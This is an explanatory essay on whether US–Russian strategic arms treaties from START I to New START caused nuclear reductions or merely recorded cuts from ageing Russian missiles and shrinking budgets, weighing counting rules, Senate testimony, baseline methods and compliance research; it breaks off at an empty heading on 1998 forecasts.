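# Did strategic arms treaties cause nuclear reductions, or record cuts that ageing missiles and shrinking budgets had already caused?

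## The treaties, the arsenals and the claim that cuts would have come anyway

Strategic arms treaties are agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Around 1990 each side had more than 10,000 warheads on such weapons. New START, the last of the treaties, limited each side to 1,550 until it expired in February 2026. *The New START Treaty* (2022), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, puts this reduction at more than 80 percent.

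People disagree about whether the treaties caused the reductions. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia could not afford to replace its missiles as they aged, and American planners had their own reasons for wanting fewer warheads, so the arsenals might have shrunk nearly as far without any treaty.

Strategic forces are land-based intercontinental missiles, long-range submarine missiles and heavy bombers, together with their nuclear warheads. A launcher is the silo, mobile vehicle or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. Treaty totals count bombers along with launchers. In 2010 the United States had 450 silos, 14 submarines with 24 tubes each, and 94 nuclear-capable bombers, for a total of 880, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010). The committee's majority recommended the treaty in that report, and five Republican senators dissented.

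One missile can carry several warheads because its last stage can steer. After the main engines burn out, this stage, a small platform holding the warheads, coasts through space, adjusts its course, releases one warhead, adjusts again and releases the next. Each warhead then falls towards its own target inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it from the heat of entering the atmosphere. This system is called MIRV, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-24, which carried ten warheads, on railway cars.

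When missiles can carry several warheads, a treaty needs more than one limit. If it limits only launchers, each side can put more warheads on every missile it keeps. The SALT I agreement of 1972 allowed this. It froze missile launchers at their existing high level, as Perfilyev, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounted in 2009. If a treaty limits only deployed warheads, meaning those that count as mounted on a missile or assigned to a bomber, a country can comply by taking some warheads off each missile and storing them. It can put them back later, which specialists call upload. A launcher limit restricts how many warheads can be put back.

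Launchers are also easier to count. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it cannot see under a missile's nose cone.

The ratio of warheads to launchers matters as well. Ten warheads in one silo make a tempting target because an attacker might destroy them all with one or two of its own, which gives the owner a reason to fire early. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Dead Hand, START and Strategy Stability* (2009) that a Russian leader who feared an American first strike would have even less time to think if Russia put much of its force on a few vulnerable land-based missiles.

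### Four treaties

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991, after almost ten years of negotiation. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet strategic weapons on their soil, took over its obligations through a separate protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to NTI, a nonproliferation organisation. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, limited each side to 2,100 launchers after three years, 1,900 after five and 1,600 after seven. Both sides met the last deadline and kept cutting. By July 2008, on Perfilyev's figures, Russia had 839 launchers under START I's counting rules, just over half the treaty's final limit.

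START II would have roughly halved the warhead ceiling and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, Russia made its final consent depend on American approval of related agreements about missile defence, and Congress never voted on the whole package. Russia renounced START II in June 2002, the day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972.

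By then George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, a much thinner agreement with five articles, fewer than 500 words, no limit on launchers and no inspections of its own. Bush had announced the American number, 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, six months before signing. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* reports that he would have preferred to cut without a treaty, but Putin wanted one. The treaty's ceiling was due to take effect and lapse on the same day, 31 December 2012, but New START replaced the treaty almost two years earlier.

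New START brought back launcher limits and inspections. It capped deployed missiles and bombers, and set a slightly higher cap on the total that included empty launchers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the higher cap was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty silos and tubes that it could fill quickly.

| | START I | START II | Moscow Treaty | New START |
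|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 31 July 1991 | 3 January 1993 | 24 May 2002 | 8 April 2010 |
| Entered into force | 5 December 1994 | Never | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 |
| Launcher ceiling (bombers included) | 1,600 deployed | No new ceiling; START I's still applied | None | 700 deployed; 800 with non-deployed |
| Warhead ceiling | 6,000 | 3,000–3,500 | 1,700–2,200 | 1,550 |
| Deadline | 5 December 2001 | 1 January 2003, later 31 December 2007 | 31 December 2012 | 5 February 2018 |
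| Did the ceiling take effect? | Yes, and both sides met it | No | No; New START replaced the treaty first | Yes, and both sides met it |

### What counts as a warhead

Each treaty had different rules for what to count, so the figures in the warhead row, which fall from 6,000 to 1,550, measure several different quantities.

Under START I, each side calculated the other's warheads from its launchers, assuming that every launcher held a missile and that every missile carried the number of warheads listed for its type. An SS-24 counted as ten warheads, however many it actually carried. The method suited two governments that did not trust each other, because satellites could do most of the checking. But it also counted missiles that had been removed. The United States emptied 50 silos of Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 and another 50 of Minuteman III missiles by 2008, and the Congressional Research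 Service notes that all 100 still counted as loaded because the silos had not been destroyed.

Russia wanted the Moscow Treaty to include definitions and counting rules like START's but did not get them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty referred to a statement in which Bush promised to reduce "operationally deployed" warheads, a phrase that neither the statement nor the treaty defined. The United States took it to mean warheads on missiles and bomber weapons kept at bomber bases, excluding some spares. Russia excluded all bomber weapons. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, and Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that it "will allow you to have as many warheads as you want."

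New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Each side declared its total every six months. Ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and choose one missile to check. Bomber weapons were harder to count, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would always have found zero. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, a number the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary.

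An American bomber that can carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, with all 20 stored in a bunker at its base, counts as 10 warheads under START I. It would have counted as 20 under START II, which counted what a bomber was equipped to carry. Under the Moscow Treaty it counts as 20 by the American method and zero by the Russian one, and under New START it counts as 1.

For a fleet of sixty such bombers, the totals are 600, 1,200, either 1,200 or nothing, and 60. The United States could therefore have lowered its count by 1,140 warheads by moving from the Moscow Treaty to New START, without removing a weapon. The true figure would be smaller, because bomber bases need not hold a full load for every aircraft. New START's ceiling is about 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's, as the Arms Control Association says, but the two treaties count warheads differently. The dissenting senators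 of 2010 warned that because New START counted so few warheads per bomber, Russia could stay within the limit of 1,550 and still have well over 2,000 real warheads.

### The claim in 2009 and the answer to it

In July 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed on the outline of what became New START. That September the Senate Republican Policy Committee published a memo opposing it, *START: Do Time Extension Instead of a Bad Treaty*. Its main argument was that the United States should not make concessions in return for Russian cuts that would happen anyway.

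The memo, which Lewis quoted at length on Arms Control Wonk in order to attack it, argued that Russia's missiles were not built for long service lives and that Russia was retiring old ones faster than it could field new ones. It predicted that even without an agreement, Russia's missiles and bombers would decline sharply over the next decade, perhaps to fewer than 500. By this reasoning, a ceiling above that level would require nothing of Russia beyond "discarding the aged systems they plan to eliminate in any event". If the United States gave up missiles of its own, or the freedom to build missile defences and conventionally armed long-range weapons, it would get in return only cuts that Russia was going to make anyway.

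A year later, the five dissenting senators wrote that Russia was already below New START's launcher limits "due to atrophy of its strategic nuclear force", and that only the United States would have to eliminate any launchers.

New START's supporters conceded much of this. The majority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought it "very likely" that economic pressure would shrink Russian forces with or without the treaty. They suspected that Russia's real aim was to stop the United States from keeping a much larger force than Russia could afford. They also attributed the Moscow Treaty's lack of inspections partly to a belief that it "merely codified decisions that each Party had already made", so neither side would want to cheat. These concessions are better evidence than the same statements from opponents because they come from people who wanted the Senate to approve New START.

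Lewis objected to the memo's use of launchers as the unit of measurement. Lewis wrote that Russia was losing launchers but putting more warheads on each new missile to keep its total at about 1,700 warheads. A forecast of launchers is therefore a poor guide to the number of warheads. If Lewis was right, New START's limit of 1,550 was slightly below the total Russia was heading for, though that depends on how the 1,700 figure counts bombers.

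The main answer in the Senate concerned the risks of having no treaty. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without one the Russians would face no limits and the United States would have no insight into what they were doing, "the worst of both possible worlds". American planners would have to guess the size of the Russian force. An underestimate would leave the country less safe, and an overestimate would lead it to pay for weapons it did not need. When inspectors began visiting Soviet and then Russian bases under the earlier treaties, some American estimates of Soviet weapons production turned out to have been too high.

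The dissenters had reason to question how much insight New START would supply. They counted roughly 600 American inspections over the life of START I, against a maximum of 180 in New START's first ten years. They calculated that the warhead checks would cover only 2 or 3 percent of Russia's missiles in any year, and they regretted the loss of the permanent American monitors outside Russia's main missile factory. The majority replied that START I's inspections had ended when the treaty expired in December 2009, and that neither government had proposed extending it. By 2010, the choice was therefore between New START's 18 inspections a year and no inspections.

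### Three versions of the claim

"The cuts would have come anyway" can mean that the treaties required no cuts, that they caused none, or that they had no value. People switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

A treaty required no cuts from a country if its ceiling was no lower than the level the country would have reached anyway. A good forecast can show this if it counts what the treaty limits and treats each country separately. The 2009 memo has such a forecast for Russian launchers but not for Russian warheads, and Russia's ageing missiles are not evidence of what the United States would have kept.

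Showing that a treaty caused no cuts is harder, because a treaty may change what a country does even if its ceiling requires no cuts from that country. Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could safely go lower "assuming parallel reductions by Russia". That suggests, but doesn't prove, that a Russian commitment made American cuts easier to accept, even if Russia was only committing to what it would have done anyway. START II never legally required anything, but Russia began destroying its rail-based SS-24 launchers, which had numbered 36 at their peak, with American help in order to meet the treaty's limits. It continued after the treaty had failed, until the last launcher was eliminated in 2007. The treaty may have prompted this, or the missiles may simply have been old.

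Even if the cuts would have come anyway, that would not show that the treaties had no value, because a treaty can be useful without removing any missiles. Inspections, for example, can correct an exaggerated estimate of the other side's arsenal. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told senators that signing New START had also removed a standing complaint of the non-aligned countries, that Washington was neglecting its own duty to disarm. Some of the supposed benefits look weaker. A ceiling well above a country's current force does little to prevent a build-up, and the committee's majority admitted that if Russia's plans left it far below New START's limits, it could openly build more weapons without breaking the treaty.

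The memo argued that the number of Russian launchers was falling without a treaty, so the United States had no reason to give anything up for one. That follows only if cuts were all the United States stood to gain. The memo discussed inspections briefly, and said that a lapse in them would probably hurt both sides equally. Lewis thought this plainly wrong, and asked whether an outsider would find American or Russian forces easier to estimate from public information.

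## How to measure what a ceiling changed

We can measure what a treaty changed by comparing three numbers for one country, one kind of weapon and one date. B, the no-treaty path, is how many weapons the country would have had on that date without the agreement. L, the ceiling, is the most the agreement allows. A is how many the country actually had.

- Slack = L − B
- Required cut = the larger of zero and B − L
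- Treaty effect = B − A

If slack is positive, the country can comply with the treaty by doing what it was going to do anyway. If slack is negative, the ceiling is binding and the country must give up B − L weapons. The treaty effect includes everything the agreement changed, whether or not the text required it. None of the formulas uses the number of weapons the country had when it signed, but the usual figures for reductions, including the 80 percent since 1990, are measured from a past level like that.

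Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers and signs a treaty that will limit it to 700 in ten years. Many of its missiles are old and it has no money to replace them, so even without the treaty it would have had 500 launchers by then. Ten years later it has 500. Its force has fallen by half and is 200 launchers below the limit, but the treaty effect is 500 − 500, or zero.

Now suppose its rival has 400 launchers and a funded programme to reach 1,000, but accepts a ceiling of 600 and builds up to it. The treaty effect is 400 launchers, because the rival would otherwise have had 1,000. This can look like a failure of arms control because the rival's force still grew by half.

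The treaty effect can be larger or smaller than the required cut. A government may go below its ceiling because the other side has also accepted one, as Admiral Mullen implied when he testified about parallel reductions. It may also treat the ceiling as an entitlement. Suppose B is 500 and L is 700. If generals use the treaty to demand "our full 700" and win funding for 600, the treaty has added 100 launchers, so its effect is −100.

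Each result holds only for its own country, unit and year. If a treaty brings a retirement forward by three years, for example, the effect is positive for those three years and then disappears. B also has to describe a world in which neither side is under the treaty, so an estimate of Russia's no-treaty path should not assume that the United States still kept to the treaty's limits.

### Four ways to estimate the no-treaty path

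The treaty specifies L, and inspectors or satellites can usually establish A. Nobody can observe B, so it has to be estimated, and any error in that estimate causes an equal error in the estimated treaty effect. If the estimate of B is 200 too high, the estimated treaty effect is also 200 too high.

Another invented country has 1,000 launchers when it signs a treaty with a ceiling of 800. It had been adding 40 a year, and its defence ministry planned to have 1,200 ten years after signing. A calculation from the ages of its missiles and the output of its factories gives 600 for the same date. After ten years, the country has 700.

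| How B is estimated | B | Required cut | Treaty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at signing | 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Earlier trend | 1,400 | 600 | 700 |
| Official plan | 1,200 | 400 | 500 |
| Model of the force | 600 | 0 | −100 |

Depending on the baseline, the same treaty removed 700 launchers or added 100.

The size of the arsenal at signing is the easiest baseline to find. Using it assumes the arsenal would have stayed the same without the treaty, so the treaty gets credit for retiring worn-out missiles but none for stopping a build-up. This baseline can also miss changes a government made during the talks.

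Extending the earlier trend accounts for a steady build-up but fails when something breaks the trend, as the collapse of a state usually does. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggested using either the level at signing or the earlier trend when there is no trustworthy estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, and called both "obviously quite crude".

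Official plans contain information that outsiders cannot easily see, such as orders already placed. But plans can exceed budgets, because ministries ask for more than they get. A government that is negotiating also has a reason to announce a large programme that it can then trade away, and a plan drafted late in the talks may already assume the treaty. One government's account of another's forces needs even more care. Lippert (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that states may be inclined to understate their own capabilities and overstate their adversaries'.

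A model of the force starts from a list of missiles by type and age, removes each one when it reaches the end of its service life, and adds new production. This is probably the best of the four methods for a country whose missiles are wearing out, but the result can depend on how long missiles are assumed to last. For example, a force of 300 missiles built in ten yearly batches of 30, now aged 6 to 15 years, will be aged 16 to 25 in ten years. If missiles last 20 years, 150 will be left. If life extension (inspection and repair that keep a missile in service past its design life) gets them to 25, all 300 will be left. Forecasts of Russia's forces depend heavily on the assumed service life. How long a missile lasts is also partly a political decision, since a government that feels threatened may pay for repairs that it would otherwise skip.

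Because of these problems, a range for B is better than a single number. If reasonable estimates run from 450 to 650, a ceiling of 700 required no cut. If they run from 600 to 800, it required a cut of between zero and 100, and the estimates don't support a more precise figure.

### Why keeping a treaty proves little

Both sides met the final limits of START I and New START, which might suggest that the treaties worked. In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, drew a similar conclusion about treaties in general from their finding that states keep most of their agreements with hardly any threat of punishment. They blamed failures more on vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected change than on cheating.

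Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They compared the reasoning to that of an imaginary school-board member who wants to show that cutting the music budget does no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without checking what the orchestras were playing. An orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments can similarly avoid breaking treaties by signing ones that are easy to comply with.

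The depth of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth depends on the level the treaty sets, not the level states actually reach, so for an arms ceiling it is the required cut, B − L, where B is the arsenal a state would have had without the treaty and L is the treaty's limit. States can comply perfectly with a treaty of any depth, including zero.

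They expected deep treaties to be rare unless states were willing to punish cheating, and used a model of trade to explain why. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and could agree to lower it by the same amount. Both would gain. But each would gain still more, for a while, by raising its own tariff again while the other kept its tariff low. The only deterrent is that the other country will respond by suspending the agreement for some number of periods. If b is what the treaty is worth to a country in each period and g is the one-time gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay as long as

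g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where n is the length of the punishment and δ is the value today of a benefit one period away. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. With a two-period punishment the bracket comes to about 1.85, and with a permanent one it comes to 19. It can go no higher, because losses in the distant future count for almost nothing.

As the tariff cut gets larger, g rises faster than b, so deeper agreements need longer punishments. In the example, a 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment, and even the threat of ending the agreement forever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. That figure depends on the numbers used in the example and is not a limit on missile reductions, but the same reasoning applies to arms treaties. If nobody is prepared to do much about violations, governments will tend to agree only to cuts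 that they have little reason to break.

The history of arms control partly fits. Downs and colleagues considered the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and it also had the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

They judged the SALT agreements of the 1970s to be shallow. When SALT I froze launchers, the United States had no land-based ones under construction. The agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it was building and allowed both sides more submarine missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers or bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985, and total weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent, counting the cruise missiles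 allowed on bombers. They quote the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who found a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides were already planning. This verdict also depends on the baseline. The Soviet Union was still building launchers in 1972, so the SALT I freeze would look deeper measured against a continuation of that earlier trend than against the level at signing or the official plans.

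START I was harder for them to explain because it made deep cuts without any provisions for enforcement, which seemed to contradict their theory. By their figures, it cut launchers and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, and the cuts were deep whether measured from the level at signing or from the earlier trend. They replied that both baselines describe "a political system that no longer exists". They wrote that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards.

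That objection seems right, and it rules out the two simplest baselines for Russia. START I may still have had an effect, but measuring it requires an estimate of what Russia, given its economy and its missiles, would have done without the treaty.

The closest parallel Downs and colleagues offer to the claim that strategic arms treaties merely recorded cuts is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to reduce the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the reductions in emissions came before ratification. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom Downs and colleagues quote, concluded in 1994 that the protocol "codified reductions" that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. The timing is consistent with that, but also with companies and governments starting early because they knew the rules were coming. The date of a cut is therefore not enough to determine whether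 a treaty caused it.

### Whether treaties screen or constrain

Political scientists have tried to separate these explanations with statistics. The most useful dispute is about a financial treaty, because far more countries could join it than have ever signed a strategic arms agreement. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, governments promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

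von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 percent. Countries that had not signed did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent. But the difference cannot all be due to the treaty, because IMF staff encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. In the four years before signing, the share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick take it, the healthy don't, and comparing the two groups afterwards reveals little about the drug.

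Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore estimated one equation for whether a country signs and separate equations for whether signers and non-signers impose restrictions. She allowed the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with the unmeasured causes of restriction. For signers the correlation was clearly negative, meaning that whatever led them to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. After this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country had liberalised, and by almost nothing after that. Between 31 and 95 percent of the effect in the standard estimate came from selection. On this account, the treaty mostly screens for countries that were already going to behave well, and changes their behaviour only a little.

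Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen its signers and constrain them. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, the governments that sign will mostly be those that expect to comply. When a crisis later makes restrictions tempting, the same risk to their reputation can deter them from imposing any. Evidence that signers were already complying before they signed is therefore not evidence against constraint. Simmons and Hopkins added that a government may remove restrictions early because it intends to sign, and that the treaty should get credit for this improvement.

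They also found a serious fault in von Stein's calculation. The equation predicting which countries sign included a variable marking the years after signing, which already shows who signed, so the method has no valid solution. When they reran von Stein's model without the correction for unmeasured causes, the first-year estimate rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between von Stein's results and the original ones came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

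Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They followed each of 66 signers over a six-year window, with signing in the fifth year. For each one, they looked for a six-year window from a non-signer with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they included membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

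The reply weakens von Stein's estimates more than the underlying worry about screening. Matching works only if the paired countries do not differ in some unmeasured way, and the method left out about a third of the signers because they had no comparable non-signer. Still, the reply gives good reason not to assume that screening explains everything. Even with 31 years of data on more than a hundred countries, the interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

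There is less evidence to work with on nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent is research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, whose non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some countries join gladly because they never wanted the bomb, while others that did want it may join under pressure and then be hindered by inspections. The two kinds look the same in the data, and a country that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls a matching study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt so far to measure the treaty's effect. They put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. The essay describes this as strong evidence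 but questions whether statistics can ever fully isolate the treaty's effect, and suggests detailed historical case studies when they can't.

Only Washington and Moscow had such large nuclear arsenals, and both signed the strategic arms treaties, so there is no similar country outside the treaties to compare them with. Researchers can instead use each country's missiles, budgets and plans to estimate what it would have done without a treaty, then check the estimate against periods when a treaty lapsed or failed. It may also help to compare weapons that a treaty limited with weapons in the same country that it did not limit. If both shrank at the same rate, the treaty probably did less than its supporters say.

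### Money, hostility and what rivals will give up

Lippert studied treaties between rivals, using 29 European agreements on conventional forces from 1919 to 2015. In 22 of them, the balance of military power between the parties did not change. In the other seven, the stronger side accepted a relative loss. Critics who say that arms control records existing facts often mean an unchanged balance, but that is a different measure from the treaty effect. If two rivals go from 1,000 tanks each to 500 each, Lippert would count no change in the balance, even if neither would have scrapped any tanks without the agreement.

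In Lippert's table of cases, the stronger side made concessions in five of the nine agreements where it was short of resources, and in only two of the other twenty. Lippert's explanation is that a government may want to save money but hesitate to cut alone, because a rival could take advantage. An agreement makes the saving safer by limiting the rival too. The budget and the treaty can then both have caused the cuts, but the test still applies. If the shortage would have forced the cut without an agreement, B is low and the treaty effect is small. If the government would have found the money rather than cut alone, B is high and the effect is large.

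The study covers only twenty-nine cases, and the researchers judged for themselves whether each government had felt short of money. It also leaves out failed proposals and cuts that governments made on their own, so it cannot show how often a shortage of money leads to cuts without a treaty. It excludes most nuclear agreements because nuclear and conventional weapons differ so much. The study gives a reason to look closely at American and Russian budgets, but it cannot replace that work.

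The late British strategist Colin Gray argued more sweepingly that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", as quoted in Payne (2020), *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*. He argued that countries arm because they are hostile, and that the hostility that makes limits desirable also prevents governments from agreeing to them. Once relations improve, limits are easy to agree and no longer matter much. The foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, quotes Gray asking, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States doesn't need arms control agreements with Britain or France.

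In terms of the test, Gray is saying that ceilings hardly ever bind. Enemies have a high B and neither side will accept an L below it, while friends have a B that has already dropped below any L they might choose. The treaty effect is close to zero in both cases.

There are good reasons to doubt that this always holds. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, argued that even hostile states nearly always share some military interests, because both can lose a war, especially a nuclear one. They also need not want the same thing from a treaty. The historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Sibylle Bauer, who attributes the paradox to "hard realists", thinks arms control is still useful, partly because it now includes information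 exchanges and other confidence-building measures.

Gray also supplied a counterexample in a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026). He wrote that the Soviet Union had dealt effectively with an American missile-defence system through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which closed off a high-technology competition. If so, a treaty between bitter rivals changed what the United States built, even though Gray thought the change was bad for the United States. Trachtenberg makes a similar complaint, that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to attack American forces came after the treaty. Measuring a treaty's effect therefore involves looking at the weapons it leaves unlimited as well as those it limits.

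Gray's argument fits the end of the Cold War better. Jervis, who defended the theory of arms control, thought it was probably no accident that arms control made its greatest progress just as the Soviet system was liberalising. So better relations probably came before START I, but that doesn't settle how much effect the treaty had. If better relations reduced the number of missiles Moscow wanted, B fell and the treaty effect was small. The effect could have been large if better relations instead made Moscow willing to give up by treaty missiles it would otherwise have kept.

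## Estimating Russia's decline without a treaty

For Russia, whose missiles were ageing, the most useful of the four baselines is the model of the force. For each type of missile it comes down to one equation:

N(next year) = N(this year) − R + P

Here N is the number of missiles in service, R the number that retire during the year and P the number of new ones. Multiplying N by the number of warheads each missile carries gives the forecast number of warheads. The starting figures come from *Russia's Strategic Forces* (Fedorov, 2005). In September 1990, the Soviet Union had 10,271 warheads on 2,500 launchers under START I's counting rules, and almost two-thirds of the warheads were on land-based missiles.

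### How missiles and submarines wore out

Soviet designers typically guaranteed their missiles for ten or fifteen years of service. This mattered little while new models kept arriving. The SS-18, a very large missile that usually carried ten warheads, went through three versions between 1974 and 1988. Once replacements stopped coming, the guarantees began to run out. In early 1998, the commander of Russia's land-based missiles said that 62 percent of them were already past their guaranteed service lives (Hoffman, *Downsizing A Mighty Arsenal*, Washington Post, 1998).

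How long a missile lasts depends partly on its fuel. The SS-18 and the six-warhead SS-19 burn corrosive liquid propellants, so their tanks, valves and seals start to deteriorate once crews fuel them. A missile that has never held fuel, called a dry missile, deteriorates much more slowly. Podvig (1998), in *The Russian Strategic Forces*, expected Russia's older SS-18s to expire between 2000 and 2005 even if the military extended their lives to 20 years. But he thought Russia could deploy about 50 dry missiles, nearly all of the same model, and keep them until at least 2010 to 2015.

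In a solid-fuelled missile, such as the ten-warhead SS-24 or the single-warhead SS-25, the propellant is a rubbery block cast inside the motor. With age the block can harden, crack or come away from the casing, and a crack can make the motor burn unevenly and burst. Technicians can't drain and replace the propellant as they can with liquid fuel. Guidance systems and electronics age in both solid-fuelled and liquid-fuelled missiles.

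Missile makers normally supply spare parts and expert inspections, and some of those makers were now abroad. Ukrainian factories had built the SS-18 and SS-24, while the SS-19 came from Moscow and the SS-25 from Votkinsk, also in Russia. Russia therefore relied on Ukraine to maintain its most heavily armed missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians and Their Nukes* called this dependence a "heavy burden" in 1997.

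Submarines declined faster than missiles. According to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian study by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a submarine can serve for 25 to 30 years if a shipyard overhauls it every seven or eight years, but for only 10 to 15 years otherwise. The Soviet Union had 62 missile submarines when it signed START I, and by January 1997 Russia had 26. The study attributes the speed of the decline mainly to missed repairs. In mid-1995 only 20 submarines were up to date with their major overhauls, and the researchers feared that the number would drop to ten by 2000.

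Russia retired some submarines because it had no missiles for them. Its six Typhoons each carried 20 missiles, with ten warheads per missile. The missiles had a service life of ten years, and their first stage had been made at a factory in Ukraine. Russia moved production of the first stage of a successor to its own territory, but every test flight failed. In March and December 1997 the navy destroyed the old missiles from two Typhoons and, with no replacements, took both submarines out of service. Russia's Security Council cancelled the successor in July 1998.

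Even so, worn-out equipment accounts for only part of the fall in the 1990s. Fedorov lists about 550 warheads on outmoded land-based missiles that Russia scrapped and about 620 on old submarines. Another 2,280 were on missiles based in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, some of them only a few years old. A model of ageing cannot show what would have happened to these missiles without START I.

### Why so few new missiles arrived

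The only new land-based missile was the Topol-M, a single-warhead successor to the SS-25. Two entered service in December 1997 and eight more in 1998. The government planned to raise output from ten a year to 40 or 50, according to *Russian Nuclear Forces in Ten Years with and without START II* (1999). *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in Transition* (Podvig, 2001) reports a target of 350 to 400 missiles in service by 2010. In January 2004 Russia had 36. Deployment ended in 2012 with 78, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

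The Votkinsk factory could have built more missiles, since it had made at least 80 a year in the mid-1980s, but it lacked paid orders. According to *Russia's Defense Industry Feet of Clay* (Kalinina and Kozyulin, 2010), state funding for the arms industry "dried up almost overnight" in 1992, and the armed forces suspended all their procurement programmes. Cooper's *Developments in the Russian arms industry* gives an index of military output that fell from 100 in 1991 to 49 in 1993, 25 in 1995 and 14 in 1997. The same industry's civilian output fell by more than 70 percent. Cooper warns that the figures are often ill defined and that nobody outside the Russian agencies knows how they corrected for inflation, but even a large error would still leave a steep fall.

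Russia's planned spending on weapons and military research, in constant 2003 dollars, fell from $10.6 billion in 1994 to $3.7 billion in 1998, and actual spending was even lower. The defence ministry later estimated that from 1996 to 2000 it had received 23 percent of the money in its long-term armaments programme, which assumed a much stronger economy than Russia had.

Small orders also made each missile more expensive. According to the Russian study's figures, Votkinsk needed to build 12 to 15 missiles a year to keep its network of suppliers together and 30 to make even a minimal profit, so ten a year was too few for either.

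In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debts and the rouble collapsed. PONARS Eurasia's *Nuclear Weapons and Russia's Economic Crisis* recounts that a deputy prime minister, Yuri Maslyukov, still announced afterwards that the country would build 30 to 40 Topol-M missiles a year. The government could not pay for them, even though they were among its highest military priorities. This is good evidence that production was low in the 1990s because Russia lacked the money.

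### The forecasts of 1998

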